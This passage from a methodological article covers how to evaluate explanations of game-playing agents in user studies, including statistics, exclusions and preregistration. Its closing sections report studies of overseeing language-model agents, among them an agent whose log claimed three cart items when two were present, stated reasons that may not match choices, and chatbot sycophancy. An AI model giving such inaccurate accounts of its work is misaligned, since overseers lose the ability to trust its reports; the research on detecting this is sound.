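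These figures may already be out of date, because Xu and Malkin collected their data before AI agents that can operate a web browser became generally available. When they tried three such agents, the agents often identified themselves as AI and refused to answer surveys meant for people, but researchers can't rely on agents to do this.

### A checklist for published studies

The last column applies each question to the 2020 Ms. Pacman study.

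| Question | Warning sign | The 2020 study |
|---|---|---|
| Did the researchers test the explanation with more than one way of choosing moments? | The benefit disappears with other moments | Yes, two |
| Did they hide the score and other direct clues? | People choose well but can't say why | They masked the score |
| Does the explanation contain the answer? | Accuracy jumps for one question or one agent | Possibly for Pacman, since the green patches often surrounded him |
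| How many sets of clips did each group see? | One agent or clip accounts for the result | Ten random sets, one HIGHLIGHTS-DIV set |
| Did a group answer without clips? | People favour the same answer for every agent | No |
| Did the order of the tasks vary? | Scores depend on what came first | No, only the order of the agents and pairs |
| Did all groups do the same amount of work? | One group takes longer or loses more people | No, groups with saliency maps had extra instructions and quiz questions |
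| Did the researchers check that people watched? | Many answers are very fast or unjustified | Yes, by counting pauses |
| Did they check for AI-written answers? | Descriptions are long, general and alike | Not needed at the time |

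## Sample size, exclusions and statistical tests

Two groups of 30 people will rarely get the same average score, even if both watch the same videos. Before researchers attribute a higher score to an explanation, they have to judge whether chance could easily have produced the difference. That judgement depends on how many people they tested, whom they excluded and how many comparisons they made.

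### The Mann-Whitney test

Both Ms. Pacman studies compared groups with the Mann-Whitney test, which uses only the order of people's scores. Huber and colleagues chose it in 2020 because their scores did not follow a bell curve. Suppose that three people who saw random clips scored 0, 1 and 3, and three who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips scored 2, 4 and 5. The test works as follows:

1. Pair every person in one group with every person in the other, which makes nine pairs.
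2. Count the pairs that each group wins, with a tie as half a win for both. The HIGHLIGHTS-DIV group wins eight and the other group wins one. The test statistic U is one of these counts, usually the smaller, so U = 1.
3. Work out how often chance would do as well. If the clips make no difference, any three of the six scores could equally well have belonged to the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV group. There are 20 such sets of three, and only two of them (2, 4, 5 and 3, 4, 5) win at least eight pairs, so p = 2/20 = 0.10.

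This p-value is one-tailed, because it counts only results that favour HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. A two-tailed test also counts equally extreme results that favour random clips, which doubles the p-value to 0.20.

The rank-biserial correlation, the effect size in both studies, is the share of pairs that one group wins minus the share it loses. Here it is 8/9 − 1/9 = 0.78. If U is the smaller count and the groups have n₁ and n₂ people, the size of the correlation is

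r = 1 − 2U / (n₁ × n₂)

The test uses only the order of the scores, so a lead of half a point counts as much as a lead of five. The p-value therefore concerns how often members of one group outscore members of the other, not the difference in means that researchers usually report beside it. A few very high scores can raise a group's mean without much changing how often its members outscore the other group's.

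### How many people a study needs

With three people per group, even if everyone in one group outscores everyone in the other, the one-tailed p is 1/20, or 0.05. Researchers can detect smaller effects with larger groups, and they choose the group size by calculating power, the chance of getting a significant result if an effect of a given size exists.

For the 2023 study, Huber and colleagues assumed an effect of 0.7, based on earlier experiments, and wanted 80% power at the 0.05 level. They calculated that they needed 28 people per group. If the 0.7 is in standard deviations, which fits their answer, a good approximation for the number per group is

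n = 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² / (0.955 × d²)

Here d is the effect size, z₁ is 1.645 for a one-tailed test or 1.96 for a two-tailed test, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power. The factor 0.955 is there because the Mann-Whitney test needs slightly more people than a comparison of means when scores follow a bell curve.

- One-tailed: 2 × (1.645 + 0.84)² / (0.955 × 0.49) ≈ 26
- Two-tailed: 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (0.955 × 0.49) ≈ 34

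A more exact calculation gives a sample size one or two people larger, so the planned sample of 28 is right for a one-tailed test but too small for a two-tailed one.

The researchers recruited 30 people per group. They analysed data from 30 people given no counterfactuals, 28 given counterfactuals from the older method by Olson and colleagues, and 23 given counterfactuals from the new method. The table shows the smallest effects, in standard deviations, that a study with groups of these sizes would detect 80% of the time.

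| Groups compared | One-tailed | Two-tailed |
|---|---|---|
| 28 and 28, as planned | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| New counterfactuals (23) and none (30) | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| New (23) and older counterfactuals (28) | 0.72 | 0.81 |

Losing seven people from one group hardly changed the size of effect the study could detect. The assumed effect size of 0.7 is a bigger problem because it is large. It corresponds to a rank-biserial correlation of about 0.38, whereas the observed difference between the new and older counterfactuals was 0.28. If the true effect is 0.28, a study with groups of this size had only a little more than a 50% chance of detecting it, even with a one-tailed test.

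The marginal benefits of saliency maps found in 2020 had even smaller effect sizes, of about 0.2. A new study would need about 100 people per group to detect an effect of that size with 80% power using a one-tailed test, or 130 using a two-tailed test. These sample sizes are rough because the conversions assume normally distributed scores.

Basing the assumed effect on earlier experiments is also risky. Small studies reach significance mostly when chance has exaggerated the effect, and significant results are more likely to be published. It is safer to choose the smallest improvement that would make the explanation worth using and recruit enough people to detect it.

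### Results in the unexpected direction

A one-tailed test needs fewer people, but it cannot detect an effect in the unpredicted direction. This is why a 2020 study reported a p-value of 0.965 when saliency maps halved the object-selection score for random clips.

The 2023 article states that its tests were one-tailed. The 2020 results table implies the same by listing each comparison with a predicted direction, and a check of the p-value confirms it. For people with saliency maps, the comparison between the two kinds of clip gave U = 206.5. With about 31 and 32 people in the groups, the U expected by chance is around 496, with a standard deviation of 73. The result is 4.0 standard deviations below that, and the published p of 0.000033 matches the corresponding one-tailed value (about 0.000034), not the two-tailed value (about 0.000069).

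The one-tailed p-value for the opposite direction is roughly 1 minus the reported p-value, and the two-tailed p-value is double the smaller of the two.

| Result | Reported | Opposite direction | Two-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020: maps lowered the object-selection score for random clips | 0.965 | 0.035 | 0.070 |
| 2023: people with the older counterfactuals outscored people with none | 0.953 | 0.047 | 0.094 |
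| 2023: people with the new counterfactuals were less satisfied than people with none, after the retrospection task | 0.996 | 0.004 | 0.008 |

It would be wrong to report the third column as if the researchers had predicted these results. They would also have counted scores in the opposite direction as a success, so the two-tailed values are the fair ones. By those values, the first two results are weak evidence and the third is strong evidence. The 2023 article reports only that the new counterfactuals did not make people more satisfied.

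A one-tailed test makes sense if researchers would do the same thing whether an explanation is harmful or merely useless. But they usually want to know which it is, and they find it hard to ignore a result in the direction they didn't predict. Huber and colleagues write that even the older counterfactuals led to a better understanding than no counterfactuals, although they had tested only the opposite prediction and the two-tailed p is 0.094.

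Two-tailed tests also weaken the evidence for some results that went as predicted. The p-value for the advantage of the new counterfactuals over the older ones rises from 0.038 to 0.076, which is no longer significant. In the 2020 paper, the effects of HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips remain significant, with p rising from 0.008 to 0.016 for object selection without maps and from 0.014 to 0.028 for choices between agents.

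### Seventeen tests

The results table of the 2020 study contains 17 p-values: eight for scores in object selection and the comparison task, eight for satisfaction and one for the written descriptions. If none of the effects were real and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95¹⁷, or 58%.

A Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05 / 17 = 0.0029. Only one result passes, the p-value of 0.000033 for HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips in object selection among people shown saliency maps. It would also pass in a two-tailed test. The next smallest p-value is 0.008.

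Correcting across the whole table is too strict for most purposes, because it guards against even one false positive among 17 tests when no single question depends on all 17. Adding a satisfaction questionnaire, for example, doesn't make the object-selection scores less convincing. Five of the 17 p-values are below 0.05, whereas chance would produce fewer than one on average. The tests share participants, so their errors may cluster, but five is still more than one would expect if there were no real effects.

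It is fairer to group the tests by the claim they support. The prediction that HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips improve performance has four:

| Task | Saliency maps | p |
|---|---|---|
| Object selection | Yes | 0.000033 |
| Object selection | No | 0.008 |
| Comparison | No | 0.014 |
| Comparison | Yes | 0.180 |

With four tests, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0125, so the first two results pass and the third narrowly fails. Holm's method gives the same protection against false positives but is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3, the next with 0.05/2 and the last with 0.05, stopping at the first failure. The third result passes under Holm's method, since its p-value of 0.014 is below 0.025. If the tests were two-tailed, its p-value would be 0.028 and it would fail, while the second result would be almost exactly on its threshold.

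So this objection does not undermine the object-selection result with saliency maps, but the result for choices between agents depends on decisions that reasonable researchers could make either way. Earlier work by Amir and Amir supports the second result, because it found the same advantage with other participants.

Three tests in 2023 compared how well people understood the agents' strategies, so the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0167. The advantage of the new counterfactuals over no counterfactuals (p = 0.001) remains significant at this threshold, but their advantage over the older counterfactuals (p = 0.038) does not.

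Counting the published p-values can also understate how many comparisons were made. In the 2020 table, object selection has four p-values, but the written descriptions have only one, for adding maps to HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips. If researchers pick a comparison after looking at a chart, they have in effect made the other three comparisons too. Only a plan written beforehand can show that they didn't choose the comparison this way.

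### Who gets excluded

Researchers exclude careless participants because their answers add noise, but excluding more of them from one group than from another introduces bias.

In 2020, the pause-counting rule removed five people from the retrospection analysis and 11 from the comparison analysis, so the results for the two tasks come from slightly different groups of people.

The test statistics show roughly which groups the excluded people came from. In the comparison task, U = 334.5 and r = 0.30 for the two groups without saliency maps, which implies about 956 pairs. Huber, Weitz and André (2021) list 33 people in each of these groups, and 62 of the 66 must have remained to make that many pairs (for example, 30 × 32 = 960). The same calculation gives 60 of the 67 people with maps. So about four people without maps and seven with them were excluded from this analysis. In the retrospection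 task, about one person without maps and four with them were excluded. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

But an exclusion rule that is the same for everyone can still affect groups differently. A participant who understands an agent after three clips may close the video without pausing it or reaching the end, and so not be counted as having watched it. In the retrospection task, people with plain HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips took less time and paused less often than the others. If a clear explanation lets people stop early, the rule may exclude some of the people who understood it best.

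In their 2023 study, Huber and colleagues excluded people who gave nonsensical written answers, people who took considerably less time than average, and people who never looked at the counterfactuals. The last criterion could not apply to the control group, which had no counterfactuals. They excluded nobody from the control group, two people from the group with the older counterfactuals and seven from the group with the new ones. If people in the control group and the group with the new counterfactuals had been equally likely to be excluded, a split as uneven as seven to none would occur only about 1% of the time.

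Excluding careless people from only one group can create an apparent effect. Suppose the counterfactuals are useless, and each group has 23 careful people who average 1.2 points and seven careless people who average 0.3. The researchers exclude the careless people from the counterfactual group because they never moved the slider, so that group's mean is 1.2. Careless people stay in the control group, so its mean is 0.99. The counterfactuals therefore appear to add 0.21 points.

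A simple check is to put the excluded people back in the sample with the worst plausible score. The lowest possible score under the 2023 rule is zero.

| Counterfactuals | Recruited | Analysed | Reported mean | Mean with excluded people at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Older | 30 | 28 | 1.18 | 1.10 |
| New | 30 | 23 | 1.65 | 1.27 |

The new counterfactuals' lead over no counterfactuals shrinks from 0.85 to 0.47 points, and their lead over the older ones shrinks from 0.47 to 0.17. This assumption is pessimistic because even a careless person gets some answers right. The smaller leads suggest that exclusions alone don't explain the main result, but could explain much of the difference between the two kinds of counterfactual.

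Researchers can avoid the problem by using only exclusion criteria that participants in every group can fail, such as a question about the game states that all groups saw. They should also publish an analysis of everyone they recruited, because designers who plan to offer an explanation need to know the effect of offering it, including to people who ignore it.

### Three answers from one person

In the comparison task, each participant chooses three times, so 30 people give 90 answers, but the answers are not independent. An attentive person is more likely to get all three right, and someone who has misread one agent may get two comparisons wrong for the same reason.

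If the correlation between one person's answers is ρ and each person gives m answers, the number of independent answers that would be equally informative is

effective answers = total answers / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With ρ = 0.3, the 90 answers give as much information as about 56 independent answers (90 / 1.6). If 70% of them are correct, the 95% margin of error is 12 percentage points, rather than the 9.5 obtained by treating all 90 as independent. If every participant got either all three right or all three wrong, the 90 answers would give only as much information as 30 independent ones.

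Huber and colleagues avoided this mistake in both studies by adding up each person's points and testing the totals. That is valid and easy to explain, but a total doesn't show whether the benefit came from one pair of agents. A mixed-effects logistic model keeps the individual answers. For the 2020 comparison task, it could look like this, where p is the probability of a correct choice:

log(p / (1 − p)) = pair + b₁ × highlights + b₂ × maps + b₃ × highlights × maps + person + clips

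"Highlights" is 1 for people who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips and 0 for the others, and "maps" is 1 for people who saw maps and 0 for the others. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, which keeps the predicted probability between 0 and 1. Suppose an average person who sees random clips has a 50% chance of choosing correctly, so the left side is 0. If b₁ is 0.85, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips raise that chance to 70%. For a more able person, whose own term is 1, the same b₁ raises the chance from 73% to 86%.

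The model treats the people as a sample from a larger population and estimates how much they vary, instead of giving each person a separate score. This accounts for the correlation between one person's answers. If there are many agents, the model can treat them the same way, and the conclusions then extend to similar agents. Three pairs are too few to estimate how much pairs vary, so the model gives each pair its own fixed value, and the conclusions hold only for those three.

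The model can also estimate how much sets of clips vary, and widen the uncertainty accordingly, if there are several sets for each selection method. It can't do this for the 2020 study, which had only one HIGHLIGHTS-DIV set per agent.

The term b₃ tests whether saliency maps help more with one kind of clip than with the other. Huber and colleagues tested the maps separately for each kind of clip, but a smaller p-value in one test doesn't show that the two effects differ. The published confidence intervals allow a rough test of that difference:

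| Task | Effect of maps, random clips | Effect of maps, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips | Difference | Standard error | Two-tailed p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | +11 percentage points | +1 | 10 | 10 | 0.32 |
| Object selection | −0.77 points | +0.05 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.15 |

Neither difference is significant. The pattern that needed explaining, in which maps helped or hurt only with random clips, may not exist.

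### What to preregister

Most of these problems arise because researchers can make decisions after seeing the data. To preregister a study, researchers publish a dated plan before collecting any data, as Huber and colleagues did in 2023. Preregistration lets readers tell planned tests from later ideas, but it doesn't improve a one-tailed test or an unequal exclusion rule.

For a repeat of the 2023 retrospection task, a useful plan might contain these commitments:

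- **Main comparison:** object-selection scores with the new counterfactuals against scores with none. All other comparisons are secondary, and Holm's method covers them as one family.
- **Direction:** a two-tailed test, with the predicted direction stated.
- **Sample size:** 80 people per group. That leaves room for exclusions, since 66 are enough to detect an effect of half a standard deviation with 80% power. Recruitment stops at 80, whatever the results look like.
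- **Exclusions:** anyone who fails a question about the game states that all groups see, or who finishes in less than a third of the median time. "Considerably less time than the average" leaves too much room for judgement. A second analysis includes everyone.
- **Scoring:** the complete answer key, including how many points a wrong tick costs and what happens if someone ticks too many objects.
- **Model:** the exact formula for any analysis of individual answers, and a simpler one to use if the computer can't fit it.

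Researchers can still explore the data in other ways, as they did in 2020 when they looked at participants with AI experience, as long as they label the results exploratory. Before they register the plan, they should run the whole analysis on invented answers. If the statistical model can't separate the explanation's effect from the effect of a single set of clips, they will find out while they can still make more clips.

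## Checking the scores against other measures

An explanation that helps people understand an agent should help them with more than one task. Someone who knows an agent's goal should find it easier to pick the right agent for a job and predict its next move, and should have some idea of when her own answers might be wrong. Researchers can therefore check a score against other measures. If the results conflict, they have to work out whether the explanation or one of the tests failed.

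### Better understanding without better choices

In 2023, Huber and colleagues showed three groups the same five still frames from each of three Ms. Pacman agents, with the agent's action written above each frame. The control group saw only these labelled frames. The other two groups also had a slider under each frame that gradually turned it into a counterfactual. One group's counterfactuals came from the method that Olson and colleagues had used in Space Invaders, and the other's came from GANterfactual-RL, a new method by Huber and colleagues.

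The new method adapts a neural network that can turn a photograph of a horse into one of a zebra without changing the background. The researchers grouped frames by the action the agent took in them, then trained the network to make a frame from one group look like a frame from another while changing as little as possible. When the researchers showed the agents the altered frames, 46% to 59% of the new counterfactuals produced the intended action, compared with 20% to 28% of the older ones.

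The researchers expected the new counterfactuals to help most and the older ones to be worse than none, because they thought most of the older ones would mislead people. The mean understanding scores were 0.80 out of 3 with no counterfactuals, 1.18 with the older ones and 1.65 with the new ones. The table gives one-tailed p-values, so a value near 1 means the difference was in the opposite direction to the prediction.

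| Groups compared | Predicted to do better | Understanding | Choosing agents | Satisfaction after the understanding task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None and older | None | 0.953 | 0.536 | 0.004 |
| None and new | New | 0.001 | 0.852 | 0.996 |
| Older and new | New | 0.038 | 0.876 | 0.546 |

The groups rank differently on the three measures. People with the new counterfactuals understood the agents best, but they were no better at choosing between them. People without counterfactuals understood the agents least but were the most satisfied. Their average satisfaction rating, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.77 after the understanding task, compared with 3.20 for people with the older counterfactuals. After the comparison task, the ratings were 3.75 and 3.14 (p = 0.008).

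The distorted pictures probably explain the low satisfaction. One participant who saw the new counterfactuals wrote that they "would have worked better if there were fewer or no artifacts".

It's harder to explain why the older counterfactuals seemed to help at all, when most didn't change the agent's action as intended. The gain may be due to chance. Longer study is an unlikely reason, because the groups spent similar amounts of time on the tasks. Another possibility is that the slider drew attention to whichever objects moved or faded, and these were often the right ones to tick. In that case, the understanding score would partly reflect where people looked, whether or not they had worked out the agent's strategy.

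### Was the comparison task too insensitive?

Huber and colleagues say participants' limited knowledge of the game kept them from making better choices. But better understanding may have improved their choices without the study detecting it. A rough calculation can test this.

Each participant made five scored choices. Someone who guesses gets 2.5 right on average, with a standard deviation of √(5 × 0.25) = 1.12. The smallest effect that groups of this size could reliably reveal is 0.71 standard deviations, or about 0.8 correct choices.

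To estimate the difference that better understanding should have produced, suppose people choose correctly if they understand both agents in a pair and guess otherwise. The group with the new counterfactuals earned 55% of the points for understanding, and the control group earned 27%. If those are the chances of understanding any one agent, the first group understands both agents in 0.55² = 30% of pairs and the control group in 0.27² = 7%. The first group would then choose correctly about 65% of the time and the control group about 54%, a difference of roughly 0.6 choices out of five. The study would have missed a difference that size more than four times in ten, so the task was indeed insensitive.

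But when a study misses a real benefit, its results usually still favour the better condition. Here the one-tailed p of 0.852 corresponds to a disadvantage of about 0.3 standard deviations for the new counterfactuals. The 95% confidence interval runs from a disadvantage of 0.85 to an advantage of 0.26, which excludes the advantage of about 0.5 that 0.6 choices would represent. Insensitivity alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, and something seems to have kept participants from using what they had learned.

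The cause may have been a lack of game knowledge, as the researchers suggest. The 2020 study fits this explanation, because HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips improved both object selection and choices there. Those participants watched videos, so they could pick the agent that visibly did better. The 2023 participants saw only still frames and had to reason from a strategy to its result. But a lack of game knowledge can't fully explain the results of the RACCER study by Gajcin and Dusparic. It used a simple grid and told people which goal mattered, yet neither group clearly beat guessing.

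It would help to test another group, who would read a correct description of each agent, such as "this agent avoids ghosts above all else", before choosing between agents. If they chose no better than chance, the problem would be a lack of knowledge about the game. If they chose well, the 2023 participants probably understood the strategies too incompletely to use them. Four of the five scored questions involved the fear-ghosts agent, so misunderstanding that one agent could lead a person to get most of the questions wrong.

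Researchers can also check whether the people who understand the agents are the same people who choose well. Group averages can't show this, but a correlation between each person's two scores can, provided that researchers allow for how noisy short tests are. The correlation they observe will be about

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

Reliability runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently a test ranks people. Two tests with three and five questions could plausibly have reliabilities of 0.4 and 0.3. Even a perfect link between understanding and choosing would then appear as a correlation of only about 0.35.

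### Naming the agent's goal

Towers and colleagues asked participants directly which of four goals an agent was pursuing, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Each of the 100 participants answered four questions with each of four explanations.

| Explanation | Correct answers | People with at least three of four right | Mean rating for understanding, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation from training | 53.0% | 44 | 3.56 |
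| Rewards the agent expects | 34.9% | 9 | 3.01 |
| Next action in words | 28.7% | 8 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 5 | 3.23 |

If all 100 people had guessed, about five would have got at least three right. Only the people who saw the video did much better than that. Those who saw the expected rewards did better than guessing overall, but mainly because they could identify one of the goals from the minus sign.

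The wrong answers also show which distinction the explanation fails to convey, which an average of 53% doesn't reveal. When the agent in the video was after dots, 46 answers named power pills and ghosts and only 41 named dots. When it was trying to lose a life, 45 answers were right, but 28 named power pills and ghosts and 21 named survival. In a short clip, an agent that runs at ghosts to die can look like one that is hunting them.

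With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. Towers and colleagues infer that people consistently misread the maps, perhaps because people and neural networks rely on different features for the same goal. But if everyone had guessed, there would be a (3/4)⁴ = 32% chance of the most common answer being wrong all four times. In 37 of 100 answers, people mistook the agent trying to lose a life for one seeking dots. That is well above the 25 expected from guessing, but it is also the largest of 12 possible confusions, so it is only suggestive.

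The researchers note that their agents sometimes played badly even when judged by their own goals, so a participant who sees the survival agent run into a ghost has good reason to reject the right answer.

### Confidence and satisfaction

The participants also rated their confidence in every answer. The table below groups the published figures, leaving out neutral answers.

| Explanation | Share of answers given with confidence | Correct when confident | Correct when not confident |
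|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 68% | 57% | 38% |
| Expected rewards | 45% | 37% | 35% |
| Next action | 55% | 28% | 33% |
| Saliency map | 47% | 24% | 18% |

Across all four explanations, people gave 859 confident answers, and 62% of them were wrong. With the video, confident answers were right more often than less confident ones, but with the other three explanations the differences in accuracy were small enough to be chance. Towers and colleagues report that accuracy fell as confidence rose for the next-action explanation, but this depends on the 57 answers at the two ends of the confidence scale. Accuracy stayed between 28% and 30% for the other 343.

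Ratings of whole explanations were no better at predicting accuracy. People rated a sentence stating the agent's next action almost as helpful for understanding its goal as the video (3.50 against 3.56), but their accuracy was 24 percentage points lower with the sentence. They gave the lowest rating to the expected rewards, which produced the second-highest accuracy. People may have rated how well they understood the sentence, which was plain and easy to follow, rather than how well it helped them understand the goal.

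Time spent was also a weak predictor of scores. People who took longer over the whole survey did somewhat better (a correlation of 0.325), but for three of the four explanations, correct and incorrect answers took about equally long.

Results like these support Gyevnar and Towers's case for objective measures. They argue that ratings can depend on who takes part and how researchers word the questions. They also argue that researchers should test whether an explanation is "actionable", meaning that it can affect what people do. That definition is too broad, because a misleading explanation can also do this. Most of the measures they propose are stricter, since they check whether people get something right.

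They would still keep the ratings because ratings indicate whether people are likely to adopt an explanation. Researchers can also compare confidence with accuracy to find people who are sure of something false, and who may be worse off than those who saw no explanation. In the 2023 study, the ratings correctly indicated that people might not want to use the counterfactuals, even though the counterfactuals worked.

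Gyevnar and Towers also recommend a baseline without an explanation, such as a plain statement of the agent's next action. In the goal study, saliency maps did slightly worse than no explanation (22.5% against 28.7%).

They also point out that an explanation can suit one purpose and not another. A developer looking for faults needs different information from a user deciding how far to trust the agent. So two tests can disagree without either being flawed.

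### Predicting actions with and without the goal

A person can predict an agent's next action in two ways. She can work out the agent's goal and plan how to reach it, or, without knowing the goal, she can find a similar case and assume that the agent will do the same again.

Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, tested which of these things people do. They recruited 147 people on Mechanical Turk and gave each a summary of one agent. In one setting, the agent moved around a 9-by-9 grid of coloured tiles, where each colour carried a reward between −100 and 100. In the other, it treated simulated HIV patients by switching two drugs on or off, based on six blood measurements that participants saw as bar charts. The researchers disguised the disease and the drugs so that medical knowledge wouldn't help.

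For each setting, the researchers made two summaries, one chosen to be most useful to a program that copies similar cases and the other to a program that infers the agent's rewards. Participants then predicted nine of the agent's actions in new situations and explained how they had made their predictions.

| Setting | Summary for copying | Summary for inferring rewards | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
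| HIV treatment | 45% | 33% | 25% |
| Coloured grid | 38% | 37% | 20% |

In the HIV setting, 78% of participants said they matched cases (one cited "similarity of the blood tests levels"), and only one participant described anything like a goal. Participants did significantly better with the summary designed for copying (p < 0.001). They predicted the agent's treatment well above chance, apparently without knowing what the treatment was for.

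On the grid, 27% of people described inferring a goal and 15% described copying, while the other answers were too vague to classify. Scores differed significantly with the method people described, but not with the summary. The 20 people who described inferring a goal got 66% right, and the 11 who described copying got 27%. That gap may exaggerate the benefit of thinking about goals, because people who try harder may both predict better and explain their reasoning more clearly.

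A person can also know an agent's goal and still predict its actions badly. If two routes to a blue tile are equally short, the goal doesn't determine which one the agent will take. Lage and colleagues avoided such ties by testing people only on grid positions with a single best move. An agent can also act against its own apparent goal. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes a method for inferring, from a language model's internal activity, which states it preferred as it moved through a grid world. The inferred preferences predicted only 29.2% of new actions when the researchers read the activity before the model reasoned about its move, and 45.2% when they read it afterwards. In three failures, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction and went that way anyway. Errors in the inferred preferences may partly explain the low figures, but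 a misread goal doesn't easily explain the collisions.

Researchers can choose prediction questions that better test whether people know the agent's goal. Suppose two goals lead to the same action in 80% of situations. On 20 random questions, someone with the right goal in mind could score 20, and someone with the wrong one would score about 16. If all 20 questions come from situations where the goals lead to different actions, the second person would score zero. The questions should also look unlike anything in the summary, so that they catch people who only copy what it showed.

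### Matching a language model to its training objective

The same questions arise on a larger scale with language models, the systems behind chatbots. Developers often train them further with a reward model, a second system that scores their answers, and it can be hard to tell which traits it scores highly. In *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026) built a program that describes those traits in plain language, for example "Increase response length and verbosity". The program also picks examples of how the language model's answers changed during training.

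To test whether the examples were informative, the researchers ran a version of goal identification, collecting 400 judgments from 20 people on Mechanical Turk. For each judgment, a participant saw four prompts with the model's successive answers and chose which of four objectives best described the trend. Participants were right 39.9% of the time with examples chosen by the program and 25.5% of the time with random examples, which is about what guessing would give.

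The significance test treats all the judgments as independent, although each person made about 20. If the correlation between one person's answers were 0.3, the roughly 200 judgments on chosen examples would be equivalent to only about 54 independent ones. The result would still be clearly better than chance.

A bigger concern is the answer key, which treats the objective the program used to select the examples as the right answer. A correct match therefore shows that the examples illustrate the description, but it doesn't show that training rewarded that behaviour. A language model also wrote the three wrong options after reading the same examples, so some of them may have been fair descriptions too. In that case, 39.9% would underestimate how well people read the examples.

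In a separate test of the objectives themselves, researchers trained new models on the objectives that different methods had found, then asked 16 people which model's answer most resembled the original model's. People chose the model trained on the program's objectives 35.6% of the time, compared with 27.1% for the closest rival method and 20.6% for a model without the extra training. This is good evidence that the program's objectives captured something real about the original model, though a participant can match two answers by style without knowing what either model was trained to do.

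### Reviewing an agent's record

Some language models act as agents that write software or operate a web browser. They leave a record of their plans, actions and stated reasons, and people increasingly have to judge the agents' work from that record.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code with a defect that made the checks fail, and sometimes code with a silent defect that passed them. The researchers had planted the defects, so they knew which code was wrong, much as the Space Invaders researchers knew that their agent couldn't see its ship.

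The study distinguishes between whether people feel they are overseeing the agent, whether they behave as if they are, and whether they catch the problem. People readily found defects that caused visible failures but often missed silent ones while remaining highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misinterpreted it. Neither their confidence nor their activity was a good substitute for testing whether they could find the fault.

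A better display doesn't necessarily fix this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that browses the web. The last tested a new display that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster (an effect of 0.65 standard deviations), but their accuracy hardly changed (0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (0.85). With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate gain in accuracy, but the rise in misplaced confidence is a concern.

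People who accepted a wrong answer often justified it by saying that the agent had followed a "reasonable" process. They may have described the process correctly, in which case they would have done well on a retrospection task despite misjudging the answer. This resembles the split between understanding and choosing in the 2023 study.

Other studies ask people to predict what a language model will do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer altered versions of a question. When they could read the model's explanation of its original answer, their mean confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

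*Neural Transparency* (2025) asked people to predict a chatbot's traits from its standing instructions. Their predictions correlated with the measured traits, but people overestimated desirable traits and underestimated sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree. Towers and colleagues suspected a similar preference for sensible goals among their Pacman participants. Unlike the Pacman study, the chatbot study measured traits from activity inside the model, which may not match how the chatbot behaves in conversation.

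### What carries over from Ms. Pacman

Much of the method still works, but several parts need replacing. Researchers can still plant a known difference, include a group that gets no explanation, and record confidence separately from accuracy.

| Part of the test | Ms. Pacman | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to choose from | The same six objects for every agent | Possible objectives, requirements or decisive steps, written for each task |
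| Choosing moments to show | Gaps between the agent's action values | Usually no such values, so researchers need another rule |
| Deciding which agent is better | Average game score | Success on set tasks, with the criteria fixed in advance |
| Checking what influenced a decision | Erase an object and run the agent again | Remove an instruction or a document and run the agent many times |

The fixed list of objects is the clearest loss, because a browsing agent may deal with ticket prices in one task and recipes in the next, and no short list covers everything that could matter to it. One alternative is to ask which step decided the outcome. Who&When contains 184 failed runs by teams of language-model agents, in which people have marked the agent responsible and the decisive mistake. *FALAT* (2026) tests a failure-tracing program against these labels, and researchers could ask participants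 the same question.

The scoring would need as much care as object selection. *FALAT* reports accuracy both for the exact step and for answers within five steps of it. If a run has 20 steps and each is equally likely to be the decisive one, someone who always answers "step 10" is exactly right 5% of the time but within five steps 55% of the time.

Judging which agent is better is harder when people's idea of a good result changes while they watch. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had to adjust what counted as correct when participants changed their plans. To keep the answer key fixed, researchers have to set the requirements themselves, but then they no longer test whether the agent did what each participant wanted.

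The record of an agent's behaviour can also be wrong. In one session, the log showed that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained two. A Pacman clip may be unrepresentative, but it shows what happened. A language-model agent's record mixes what happened with the agent's own account of it, so researchers should build the answer key from the cart's contents rather than the log.

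The agent's stated reasons need a similar check. Suppose an agent books through a particular website and writes that it chose the site for its price. Researchers can hide the prices and repeat the task, but they need many runs because the agent may act differently each time. If it picks that website in 40 of 50 runs with prices and 38 of 50 without, the price probably had little effect on the choice. A participant who repeats the agent's explanation should then not be marked correct.
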